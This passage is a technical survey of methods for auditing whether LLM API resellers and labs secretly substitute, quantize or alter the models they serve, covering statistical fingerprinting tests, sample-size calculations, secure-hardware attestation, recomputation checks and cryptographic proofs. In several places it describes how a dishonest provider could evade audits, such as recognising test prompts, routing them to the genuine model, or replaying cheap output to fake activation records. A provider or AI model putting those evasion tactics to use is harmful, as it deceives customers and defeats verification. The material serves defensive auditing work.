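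The seven flags vary in how strongly they suggest substitution. One endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the stored answers on 47.9% of questions, compared with 4.3% for the official model. In a separate experiment with four models, a different model disagreed with the reference on 21% to 56% of such questions, so this endpoint behaved much as a different model would. Two other Opus endpoints disagreed on only 8.2% and 9.0%, close to the threshold for a flag.

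Cheaper endpoints failed the test more often. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 in two price tiers, and the test flagged the cheaper tier on five of them and the more expensive tier on one. The researchers anonymized the platforms and don't claim to know what caused the differences.

The test is not designed to catch quantization. It flagged none of nine third-party endpoints, most of which were labeled as 8-bit or 4-bit. Fang and colleagues count this as a strength because they want to avoid accusing hosts over ordinary differences in how they run a model, though a customer who paid for full precision would see it as a gap. A more sensitive version, which compares endpoints question by question, distinguished three of the five GLM-4.7 hosts from the official endpoint.

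A dishonest reseller could beat the test by recognizing the questions and sending them to the real model. The auditor can make this harder by generating new questions and wording them as ordinary requests. In a smaller trial with reworded questions sent one at a time, the test still detected all ten substitutions.

### Asking a model to choose at random

When asked to pick a random number, a language model returns some numbers far more often than others, and the most frequent numbers differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these patterns to build a test called distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA).

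The test uses five short prompts, three in English and two in Chinese, that ask the model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colors. The auditor first sends each prompt to the official API 1,000 times and records how often each answer appears. To audit a suspect endpoint, the auditor then sends it each prompt 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

For each prompt, the auditor compares the two sets of counts with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

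χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

The sum runs over every choice at both endpoints. The expected counts are calculated as if each choice had the same probability at both endpoints. A large χ² gives a small p-value for that prompt.

The auditor then combines the five p-values, p₁ to p₅, into one:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], and p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

This formula gives great weight to very small p-values. Suppose one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, which is no evidence. The first adds about 318 to the sum and the others add nothing, so T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. One prompt with a very small p-value is enough to flag the endpoint, which helps because two models may give the same answer when asked for a favorite color but different answers when asked for a number.

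Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with 1,000 audits per pair. On average, their test clearly separated honest endpoints from substituted ones, even when both models came from the same family. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, but its average p-value was still about 0.005.

In the cost analysis of four of the models, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. Collecting the reference answers, which the auditor can reuse, cost 6 to 96 cents. With 50 answers per prompt, the test made the correct decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of these models. But this average includes 15 substitutes for every honest endpoint, so a test that caught every substitute could wrongly flag an honest endpoint nearly 8% of the time and still score 99.5%.

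The researchers have not yet tried the test on real resellers. Its five prompts are fixed and repeated 50 times each, so a reseller could easily recognize them and answer them with the real model. The preferences also depend on the settings, so an endpoint that serves the real model can fail the test if its system prompt is different.

### Watching one endpoint for changes

The three tests that check resellers' honesty without needing the model's weights all compare the suspect endpoint with an official or other trusted one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead compares an endpoint with its own earlier behavior. Its method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses inputs for which the model is almost equally likely to output either of two tokens.

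Such inputs are useful because a low temperature magnifies small differences between token scores. If the two leading tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, the model samples them in the ratio exp((z₁ − z₂)/T) at temperature T. When the scores are tied, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If a small change to the model then raises the first score by 0.05, the split at a temperature of 1 is about 51 to 49. At a temperature of 0.01, the ratio is about 148 to 1, so the second token almost never appears. An input with a clear favorite would give the same token before and after the change.

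To find these inputs, the auditor sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. In theory, exact ties should almost never happen, but they do because computers round numbers and the same calculation can come out slightly differently from one run to the next.

The auditor then sends up to five of these inputs 50 times each to record the usual answers, and later sends each one three more times as a check. Under the simplest rule, the auditor reports a change if a token appears in one set of answers but never in the other. With only three new answers, this rule raises too many false alarms, because an unchanged model that picks two tokens equally often has a 25% chance of giving the same one all three times.

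For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the total variation distance across the inputs. For one input it is

TV = ½ Σ |p(token) − q(token)|,

where p and q are a token's share of the old and new answers. An even split that collapses to a single token gives a distance of 0.5. The researchers reported a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four.

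Researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The other seven had no direct confirmation, so some may have been changes to the software or hardware rather than the model.

At the average price of the endpoints monitored, checking one every hour would cost about $0.52 a year, plus less than a cent for setup. Most of these endpoints served cheap models, so the same checks on a leading model would cost more. In laboratory tests, the method was about as good as MMD at detecting small changes and cost a thirtieth as much. It could often detect a single step of extra training.

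This sensitivity also makes a report of a change hard to interpret, since the cause might be a new model or a software update that no user would notice. The researchers found inputs suitable for the method on only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched, and sometimes had to pay for extra reasoning tokens. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the auditor could not see the first token. It also doesn't suit models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose temperature customers can't change.

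### When the lab itself is the suspect

Anyone can download an open model's weights and run a trusted copy as a reference. For a closed model, the only reference is an endpoint that the lab supplies or authorizes. An auditor can use that endpoint to test a reseller. But if the lab is the suspect, the auditor would be comparing the lab's endpoint with itself, and a secretly weakened model would pass.

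| Test | Reference it needs | Reseller of a closed model | Lab that built the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from a trusted endpoint, or earlier answers | Yes | Change only |
| Rank-based test | The model's weights | No | No |
| LLMmap | A library of answers from known models | Yes | Only a match to the library |
| KBF | Stored answers from the official API | Yes | Change only |
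| DFA | Stored answers from the official API | Yes | Change only |
| B3IT | Earlier answers from the same endpoint | Change only | Change only |

Comparing the same model across several providers gives an auditor only limited evidence. Fang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five providers, and each disagreed with the stored answers on about 6% of questions. The similar rates make it unlikely that any one provider was serving a different model from the other four. But Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, so the comparison can't show whether all five were serving the model Anthropic evaluated before release.

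An auditor can also compare the model's benchmark scores with those the lab published. If the model now scores far lower, something is wrong. But small differences prove little, because benchmarks are too coarse to catch many substitutions. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad set of exam questions and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. Temperature also affects the score, so if the lab doesn't disclose its settings, an auditor can't rule them out as the cause of a lower score.

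The auditor can still test whether a lab's model has changed. Fang and colleagues repeated their questions on GLM-5 after six months, using the servers of its developer, Z.AI, rather than a reseller's. The model disagreed with its original answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%. The probability of such a rise by chance was less than one in a billion, but the test can't show whether Z.AI changed the weights, their precision or the software around them.

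Auditors have to start collecting a model's answers before they suspect anything. If they start on the day the model is released, they can later show that it has changed since then, but they can't show that the released version was the one the lab tested.

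## Can a test catch a provider that swaps only some requests?

A provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model still gives an auditor nine genuine answers out of ten. A test that easily catches a complete swap can therefore miss a partial one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe partial substitution as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε) × P + ε × R.

P is the distribution of the named model's answers, R is the distribution of the substitute's answers, and Q is the distribution of the answers the customer receives. The fraction of requests that go to the substitute is ε (epsilon), which is 0 for an honest provider and 1 for one that swaps every request.

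Swapping even a small fraction ε of requests is profitable. In the earlier pricing example, a 10% swap saved 9% of the bill. But the auditor has to notice a slight rise in results that also occur by chance, and as ε shrinks, detection gets harder much faster than the savings fall.

### How many requests an audit needs

Suppose an auditor has a rule for marking answers that look atypical of the named model. The rule marks 5% of honest answers by mistake and 42% of the substitute's answers. These rates come from an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and Qin on a small Qwen model, in which the "substitute" was a 4-bit copy of the 16-bit original. If the provider swaps 10% of requests, the share of atypical answers rises only slightly:

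0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 42% = 8.7%.

To tell p₁ = 8.7% from p₀ = 5%, the auditor needs approximately

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² ≈ 260 requests.

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 to 80% power. Out of 260 answers, an honest endpoint would give 13 atypical ones on average and the cheating endpoint would give 22 or 23. Either count can easily be four higher or lower by chance, so the two endpoints sometimes look alike.

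The researchers also give a simpler formula, ln(1/δ)/(εq), where q is the share of the substitute's answers that look atypical and δ is the chance of missing the swap. With δ = 5%, the formula gives 72 requests. But that is only the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one atypical answer from the substitute, and it ignores the atypical answers that an honest model produces. An honest model's answers look atypical 5% of the time, so an auditor who flagged every endpoint with at least one atypical answer in 72 would wrongly flag 97.5% of honest endpoints (1 − 0.95^72).

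The figure of 72 requests also assumes 95% power, and at that power the full calculation gives about 490 requests. The table compares the two calculations at 80% power.

| Requests swapped | Atypical answers | Requests needed | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.5% | 15 | 8 |
| 25% | 14.3% | 50 | 16 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 260 | 39 |
| 5% | 6.9% | 950 | 77 |
| 1% | 5.4% | 22,000 | 384 |

If a provider swaps only a small share of requests, halving that share halves its saving but roughly quadruples the number of requests an auditor needs to detect the swap. Under the simple formula, that number would only double.

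The simple formula works if honest answers almost never look atypical. For a test of 72 requests with a 5% false-alarm rate, at most 0.07% of honest answers could look atypical (0.05/72). Proving a rate this low takes thousands of reference answers. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, even 3,000 reference answers with no atypical ones would support a test of only 50 requests.

### Similar models are harder to tell apart

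The number of requests needed also depends on how different the substitute is. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers with 25 factual and reasoning questions per model, each asked five times. To measure how well this test detects partial swaps, they mixed answers from the official models with answers from cheaper ones. The table shows how often the test flagged the mixture.

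| Named model | Substitute | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% |

GPT-6 Luna would be an obvious substitute for Astra because it is a cheaper model from the same company, but the test almost always missed it when it answered a quarter of the requests. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose questions that the substitutes tended to get wrong and then reused the same answers in the simulation. The knowledge test by Fang and colleagues had similar limits. With two rounds of questions, it caught four cheap substitutes 95% of the time only when they answered at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the substitute.

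One real reseller, which charged the official price, had results that looked like a partial swap. In the first round, its answers under the name GPT-6 Astra were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those from OpenAI's API. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the reseller's answers were 24.8 points less accurate than OpenAI's. Some answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature and the 2026 Super Bowl had not happened yet, while other answers to the same questions were correct. Routing some requests to an older model could explain this, but the researchers could not identify such a model.

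### Honest providers also differ

More requests reduce the effect of chance, but they don't remove lasting differences between honest providers. Suppose one honest host's settings make 6% of its answers look atypical instead of 5%. That extra percentage point looks the same as a 2.7% swap (1/37). With the 22,000 requests needed to detect a 1% swap, the test would flag this host almost every time.

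Hosts choose their own sampling temperature, default system prompt and precision, and may also apply penalties that make the model less likely to repeat words. Few hosts document all of these choices. The serving software matters too. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) explains that programs differ in how they format a conversation and split it into tokens, so the same model can get different scores. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared six such programs on open models and found that the software could change the output even with identical weights and sampling settings.

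These differences can cause false alarms. Miao and colleagues' random-choice test flagged the real GPT-6 Sol in every audit when they gave the model a persona or a long, neutral system prompt. In the study by Wu and colleagues, one reseller's Claude Opus 5 answered 77.6% of questions correctly, compared with 96.8% for the official model. But the reseller appeared to run the model inside a programming tool, and it reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than Anthropic did. A very long added prompt could explain the lower accuracy without any change of model.

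A fair test must pass the named model under every legitimate configuration, not just the one the auditor uses. Statisticians call a null hypothesis that covers all these configurations composite. It makes the test less sensitive, because the auditor has to set the threshold high enough for the most unusual honest host, and some substitutes will fall below it and go undetected.

### API-TAIL: looking for individual outliers

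In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish honest variation from partial substitution by how each affects a batch of answers. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the answers a little, while a partial swap leaves most unchanged and adds a few that the named model would have been very unlikely to write. They look for those few answers in three steps.

First, the auditor scores how surprising each answer is. The auditor runs a copy of the named model over the returned text and records the probability it gives to each token. The surprise of a token is −log(probability), so an unlikely token has a high value. The score for the whole answer is

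z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²),

where s is the surprise of each token, H is the average surprise the model would expect at that point if it were writing the text itself, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer from the named model should usually score near zero.

For example, suppose an answer has 25 tokens, and at each position the named model gives one token a 90% chance and another a 10% chance. The model would choose the unlikely token 2.5 times on average. An answer with eight unlikely tokens would score about 3.7.

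Second, the auditor fits one temperature to the whole batch, because a host that uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumed will return answers that all look slightly too surprising. The software tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. A small swap barely changes the fitted temperature. In one experiment with long answers, swapping 10% of requests moved it only from 0.849 to 0.869, so the substitute's answers still stood out.

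Third, the auditor counts the answers that score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor runs the named model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, penalties, precisions and system prompts. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed no more than 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 such answers out of 200.

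### What API-TAIL caught and missed

Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They judged honesty from the hosts' documentation and a short check of whether each endpoint obeyed the temperature setting, so they could not be certain which model each one ran. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%.

When the researchers left penalties out of the legitimate configurations, the test wrongly flagged Qwen's own developer in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Including penalties reduced the rate to 3.5%.

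The researchers then made partial swaps by mixing real answers from cheaper models with answers from the named model. When 10% of 200 requests were swapped, the test detected the swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test caught none of the 10% swaps in short answers when the researchers required them to tolerate the same range of configurations.

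The table shows the test's power on long answers, with each host's default settings and Qwen3.8-27B as the named model.

| Substitute | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same earlier release of Qwen, served by different companies. The test usually caught a 10% swap when the outside host served the substitute, but never when the developer's own platform did. Doubling the number of requests to 400 made no difference. The developer's settings probably made the old model's answers look typical of the new one, leaving the auditor almost no outliers to count. On short answers with fixed settings, the test caught the same substitute 42% of the time.

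An honest host can also fail the test if its settings fall outside the legitimate range. One host openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. If hosts published their settings, an auditor could test each host against its stated configuration and use a lower threshold.

Like the rank-based test, API-TAIL needs the named model's weights. If the model is closed, only its developer, or someone the developer trusted with the weights, could use API-TAIL to check resellers.

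### IRIS: estimating the fraction

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a method that needs only text. It prompts an endpoint for short random strings, such as 16 zeros and ones or eight digits. Like the random-choice test, it relies on differences between models' answers, such as how often they repeat a digit. A classifier trained on strings from known models uses 179 such features to estimate how typical each answer is of the named model.

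Before sending anything to the suspect endpoint, the auditor collects strings from trusted copies of the named model and the likely substitutes. The auditor uses these to estimate how often each model's answers look atypical, calculates from those rates how many requests the audit needs, and then fixes that number and the threshold. Customers can therefore know the cost in advance, and the auditor can't keep sending requests until the result looks suspicious.

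If the endpoint fails, the auditor can also estimate how many requests the provider swapped. Let f be the share of atypical answers from the suspect endpoint, a the share from the honest model and q the share from the substitute. Then

estimated ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

With the earlier figures, an observed share of 8.7% gives (8.7 − 5)/(42 − 5) = 10%. After 260 requests, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so the true fraction could be from about 1% to 19%. If the auditor doesn't know which model was substituted, q is unknown, but setting it to 100% gives a minimum estimate of the fraction, here about 4%.

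Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested the method on 17 models available through OpenRouter. They again simulated the swaps by mixing real answers, and used 80 requests per audit with a strict 1% significance level.

| Requests swapped | Audits that flagged the endpoint | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 6% |
| 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 67% | 20% |
| 30% | 85% | 30% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

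The 85% power at ε = 0.3 is an average over 218 of the 272 possible pairs of named model and substitute. The researchers left out the other 54 because the models' strings were too similar for the test to be useful. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, which a provider might well substitute for one another. The test caught a 30% swap at least 95% of the time for only about half of all 272 pairs.

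The researchers also underestimated how many requests the test would need. In a separate trial, they aimed for 90% power against a 30% swap and calculated that this would take 112 requests on average. Actual power averaged 73% and reached 90% for only 17.8% of the pairs they could test. They had only about 33 answers per model for setting the thresholds, so more reference answers should help.

The formulas assume that the provider swaps each request independently, but real swaps often come in runs. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, for example, tended to affect several requests in the same conversation. When the researchers simulated a 30% swap in runs of about 16 requests, the test's power fell from 100% to 77% for one pair of models. The estimated fraction of swapped requests was still right on average, but its 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 35% of the time. Spreading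 an audit over many sessions and several days would reduce this problem.

### When providers of the same model disagree

The researchers also used the method to compare real hosts of three open models. They found a difference within 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that advertised the same model. The method couldn't distinguish the remaining pair, which served Llama 3.3 70B in two different 16-bit formats.

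Several of the hosts openly advertised different precisions, so these results don't show that nearly every host was cheating. For example, one served a DeepSeek model at 4 bits, and the test easily distinguished it from another host that used 8 bits. Two hosts of Mistral Nemo both advertised 8 bits, yet the test distinguished them almost perfectly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute that difference to the low-level software that runs the calculations, which is plausible, but the test can't confirm it.

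API-TAIL counts some lower-precision copies as legitimate and mostly lets them pass, but IRIS often flags them. Those flags are useful only if the host promised a higher precision.

### Testing continuously

A provider may start swapping requests after it has passed an audit, so a customer might prefer to keep testing. But if the customer uses an ordinary test, checks the p-value after every answer and stops the first time it falls below 5%, the false-alarm rate rises well above 5%, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

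*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) offers a way around this. For each possible value of ε, the auditor simulates a few answers from stored ones and scores them along with the endpoint's new answer. The auditor then divides the new answer's score by the average score of the whole group. If that value of ε is correct, this ratio averages 1. The auditor multiplies the ratios as answers arrive and rules out any value of ε whose product reaches 20. The product for the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor checks.

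After each request, the auditor can update the range of values not yet ruled out for the fraction of requests swapped. In a simulated routing audit using real model replies, these ranges remained valid under continuous monitoring, while ordinary confidence intervals did not.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the 10 cheats among the 100 resellers in the earlier example each swap only 10% of requests. IRIS achieved 30% power with a 2% false-alarm rate at that level. If an auditor tests all 100 resellers with the same power and false-alarm rate, on average the auditor catches three cheats and wrongly flags about two honest resellers. About 95 resellers pass, but seven of them are cheating, so a pass lowers the chance that a reseller is cheating only from 10% to about 7%. If the 10 cheats swapped every request, a good test would catch nearly all of them, and a pass would be much more reassuring.

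An auditor can make a pass more informative by reporting the largest share of requests that the provider could have swapped given the result. In the earlier example, the test found 13 atypical answers out of 260, which is the average for an honest endpoint, but that result is also compatible with a swap of up to about 8% of requests. This limit applies only to the substitute model the auditor assumed, and a model more similar to the original could have answered a larger share.

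These calculations also assume that the provider handles the auditor's requests like any other customer's. Zhang, Zhang and Qin warn that a provider may treat suspected test traffic differently, and cite research in which researchers tuned a weaker model to pass such tests. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that the provider has not made a careless or wholesale swap, but it does little to rule out deliberate cheating.

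## Can a provider prove which model it ran?

Providers have evidence that outsiders can't get from answers alone, such as model weights and server records. It is hard to share this evidence in a form that customers can check and a dishonest provider can't fake.

### What a signed receipt would contain

A provider could send a signed receipt with every answer. The receipt would contain several hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file or text. Changing one weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A provider can publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights.

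| Entry on the receipt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Identifies the exact model, including its precision |
| Hash of the serving software and settings | Covers the temperature and reasoning effort |
| Hash of the system prompt | Reveals any change in the standing instructions |
| Hash of the request, plus a random number chosen by the customer | Stops the provider from reusing an old receipt |
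| Hash of the answer | Ties the receipt to the text the customer got |
| Signature | Shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it |

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that signs most of this information. It saves time by hashing the weights only once, at startup, and by signing results in batches. For four answers A, B, C and D, the software would hash A with B and C with D, hash those two results together, and sign only the final hash. The customer who received A could recalculate the final hash from A, the hash of B, and the combined hash of C and D. In a batch of 1,024 answers, each customer would need ten hashes in addition to their own answer.

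The provider writes the receipt, however, and could put the expensive model's hash on a cheap model's answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses ordinary signed receipts for this reason. A false receipt would still be useful evidence if an investigator later learned which model had run. To make receipts believable from the start, a provider needs one of the methods in this table.

| Method | What the provider commits to | Check | Added cost | Whom customers must trust |
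|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Hashes of the software and weights | A report signed by the chip | Usually a few percent of speed | The chipmaker, and anyone who can physically reach the server |
| Recomputation | The answer, sometimes with a summary of the model's internal activations | A second run of some requests | One fast run for each request checked | The checker, who needs the weights |
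| Cryptographic proof | The weights, in hidden or open form | A mathematical proof for each answer | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original computation | The proof system and its software |

### Secure hardware

Recent Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software running there. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint this way:

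1. As the server starts, the processor hashes the operating system and the serving program.
2. The program creates an encryption key that never leaves the protected area.
3. It hashes the model's weights and checks that the result is the one registered for that model's name.
4. The chip signs a report on the software.
5. The customer checks the chipmaker's signature and the software's hash, then sends requests over a connection that only the protected program can decrypt.

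The chip's attestation shows only which program is running, and customers rely on that program to identify the model. They therefore need to be able to inspect the program's source code, but the provider can keep the weights private.

Cai and colleagues measured how much protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. It cut output by 15.4% when the server handled one request at a time, but by only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to how providers work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-configured software, and 30% to 40% with standard software. Encryption added about 12 millionths of a second to each command sent to the chip, and bundling the commands removed most of the delay. Both work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology,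 and they did not test its security. Their figures also exclude any slowdown from attestation, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that an attestation layer did not slow the model any further.

Someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, in an attack called TEE.fail, placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run an AI model outside the protected area and also defeat Nvidia's safeguards. A hacker would rarely get close enough to attach such a device, but a provider that owns its servers can. Attestation is therefore more convincing from a reseller that rents machines in someone else's data center. Song adds that attestation depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's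 Trainium.

### Running the request again

Someone who has the weights can also check an answer by running the request again, but the rounding differences mentioned earlier make an exact match unlikely. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests they are processing. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers.

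The Token-DiFR method checks each token separately. The checker feeds the provider's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which scores every position in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer. At each position, the checker compares the provider's token with the one the trusted copy would have chosen after the provider's earlier tokens, so one small difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

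The checker must also repeat the provider's random choices. Many programs make these by adding noise to each token's score and picking the highest total:

total = s + T × g,

where s is the model's score, T is the temperature and g is a random number. If the provider and checker start from the same seed, they get the same values of g. The checker then measures how far the provider's token falls below the checker's own first choice. A total of 8.29 against 8.31 could easily be a rounding difference, while 5.3 against 8.3 could not. The method caps very large gaps and averages over many tokens.

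The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the altered setup looks more suspicious than a batch from an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit copy of the model | 8-bit storage of earlier results | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
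| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

A few hundred tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit copy, although an auditor who wanted a false-alarm rate below 1% would need closer to 1,000. The small temperature change was hard to detect because servers that ran the model as claimed, but on different chips, varied about as much.

If the provider doesn't share its seeds, the checker can still send requests at temperature zero, which involves no random choice. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq and Silicon Flow performed roughly as expected for their advertised precision. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but at least two of them were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the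 gap. A dishonest host could evade this check by serving the real model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at every other setting.

### Recording the model's activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save evidence while generating the answer. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer, because rounding affects large numbers least. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes. The checker later recalculates the activations and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in rough size, or if their finer digits differ too much.

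Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 such mismatches. Runs with a secretly altered prompt had at least 67, even when the addition was only a few words, and runs with a different model had at least 125. The test therefore made no errors, but the researchers chose its threshold after seeing results like these. They expect it to have trouble with 8-bit copies, small amounts of extra training and very small prompt changes. Karvonen and colleagues developed a similar record that identified 4-bit copies from two tokens and took up 25% to 75% less space.

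Neither record proves that the named model wrote the text. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the finished text through the named model to collect genuine activations. This could save money because a model processes existing text several times faster than it generates new text. Token-DiFR would detect the substitution, because the named model would often have chosen different tokens.

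Recomputation is particularly good at finding partial substitution, because a checker can judge answers one at a time. If a provider swaps a fraction ε of requests and a checker reruns m of them at random, the chance of including at least one swapped request is

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

If a provider swaps the model on 10% of requests, checking 30 requests gives a 96% chance of catching at least one swap. The text-only test in the earlier example needed about 490 requests for a similar chance of detection. The calculation assumes that the check is nearly always right about each answer and that the provider can't tell in advance which answers will be checked.

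*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this arrangement in real use. The project trained a model with the help of untrusted computers, and TOPLOC checked their work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it. The computers' operators earned rewards for work that passed and faced penalties for work that failed. Since they didn't know which results would be checked, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

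Like API-TAIL, these checks need the model's weights, so outsiders can't run them on a closed model without the lab's help. A lab can use them to find its own faults, like the ones that affected Claude in 2025. An outside auditor would also need to see the customer's request and the model's answer, which some customers would not allow.

### Making the model repeatable

Thresholds would be unnecessary if the same request always gave the same result. Karvonen and colleagues point to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the server is handling. On identical hardware with identical software, a checker can then demand an exact match, so a dishonest provider can't pass off small changes as rounding differences. A provider using ordinary software could instead record the conditions of each run. Most conditions, such as the chip and the software version, rarely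 change. The number of requests processed together changes constantly, but recording it takes only one extra number per step.

Providers that use many kinds of chips would find exact repetition harder, because the checker would need to match or simulate each one.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check the model's calculation without repeating it or having the weights. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and then proves that the committed model produced a given answer from a given prompt.

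Checking can be much cheaper than calculating. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To test a claim that A × B = C, a checker can pick a random column of numbers r and see whether

A × (B × r) = C × r.

If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 8,192 rows and columns, the check takes about 200 million multiplications, while recomputing C would take 550 billion. Proof systems use related random checks that also cover the model's other steps and work for someone who can't see the tables.

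Producing the proof takes most of the computation. The table shows the progress in producing proofs, though the systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | About 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB |

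The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the others come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). A Sable proof covers every token of the answer, the random sampling and where the answer stopped. Producing the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. One processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

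These proofs work with whole numbers, so Solberg had to convert the model to integer arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. On two newer Qwen models, the conversion changed scores on two standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. A provider would have to serve the converted model, and customers would have to accept it as the one they were buying. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights. Someone could reconstruct the weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits only open models.

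Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only one token, the most likely one after a stretch of text. An optional mode checks every token of an answer by a looser standard. According to Solberg, it doesn't check random sampling, and an answer the provider cut short would pass as a complete, shorter one.

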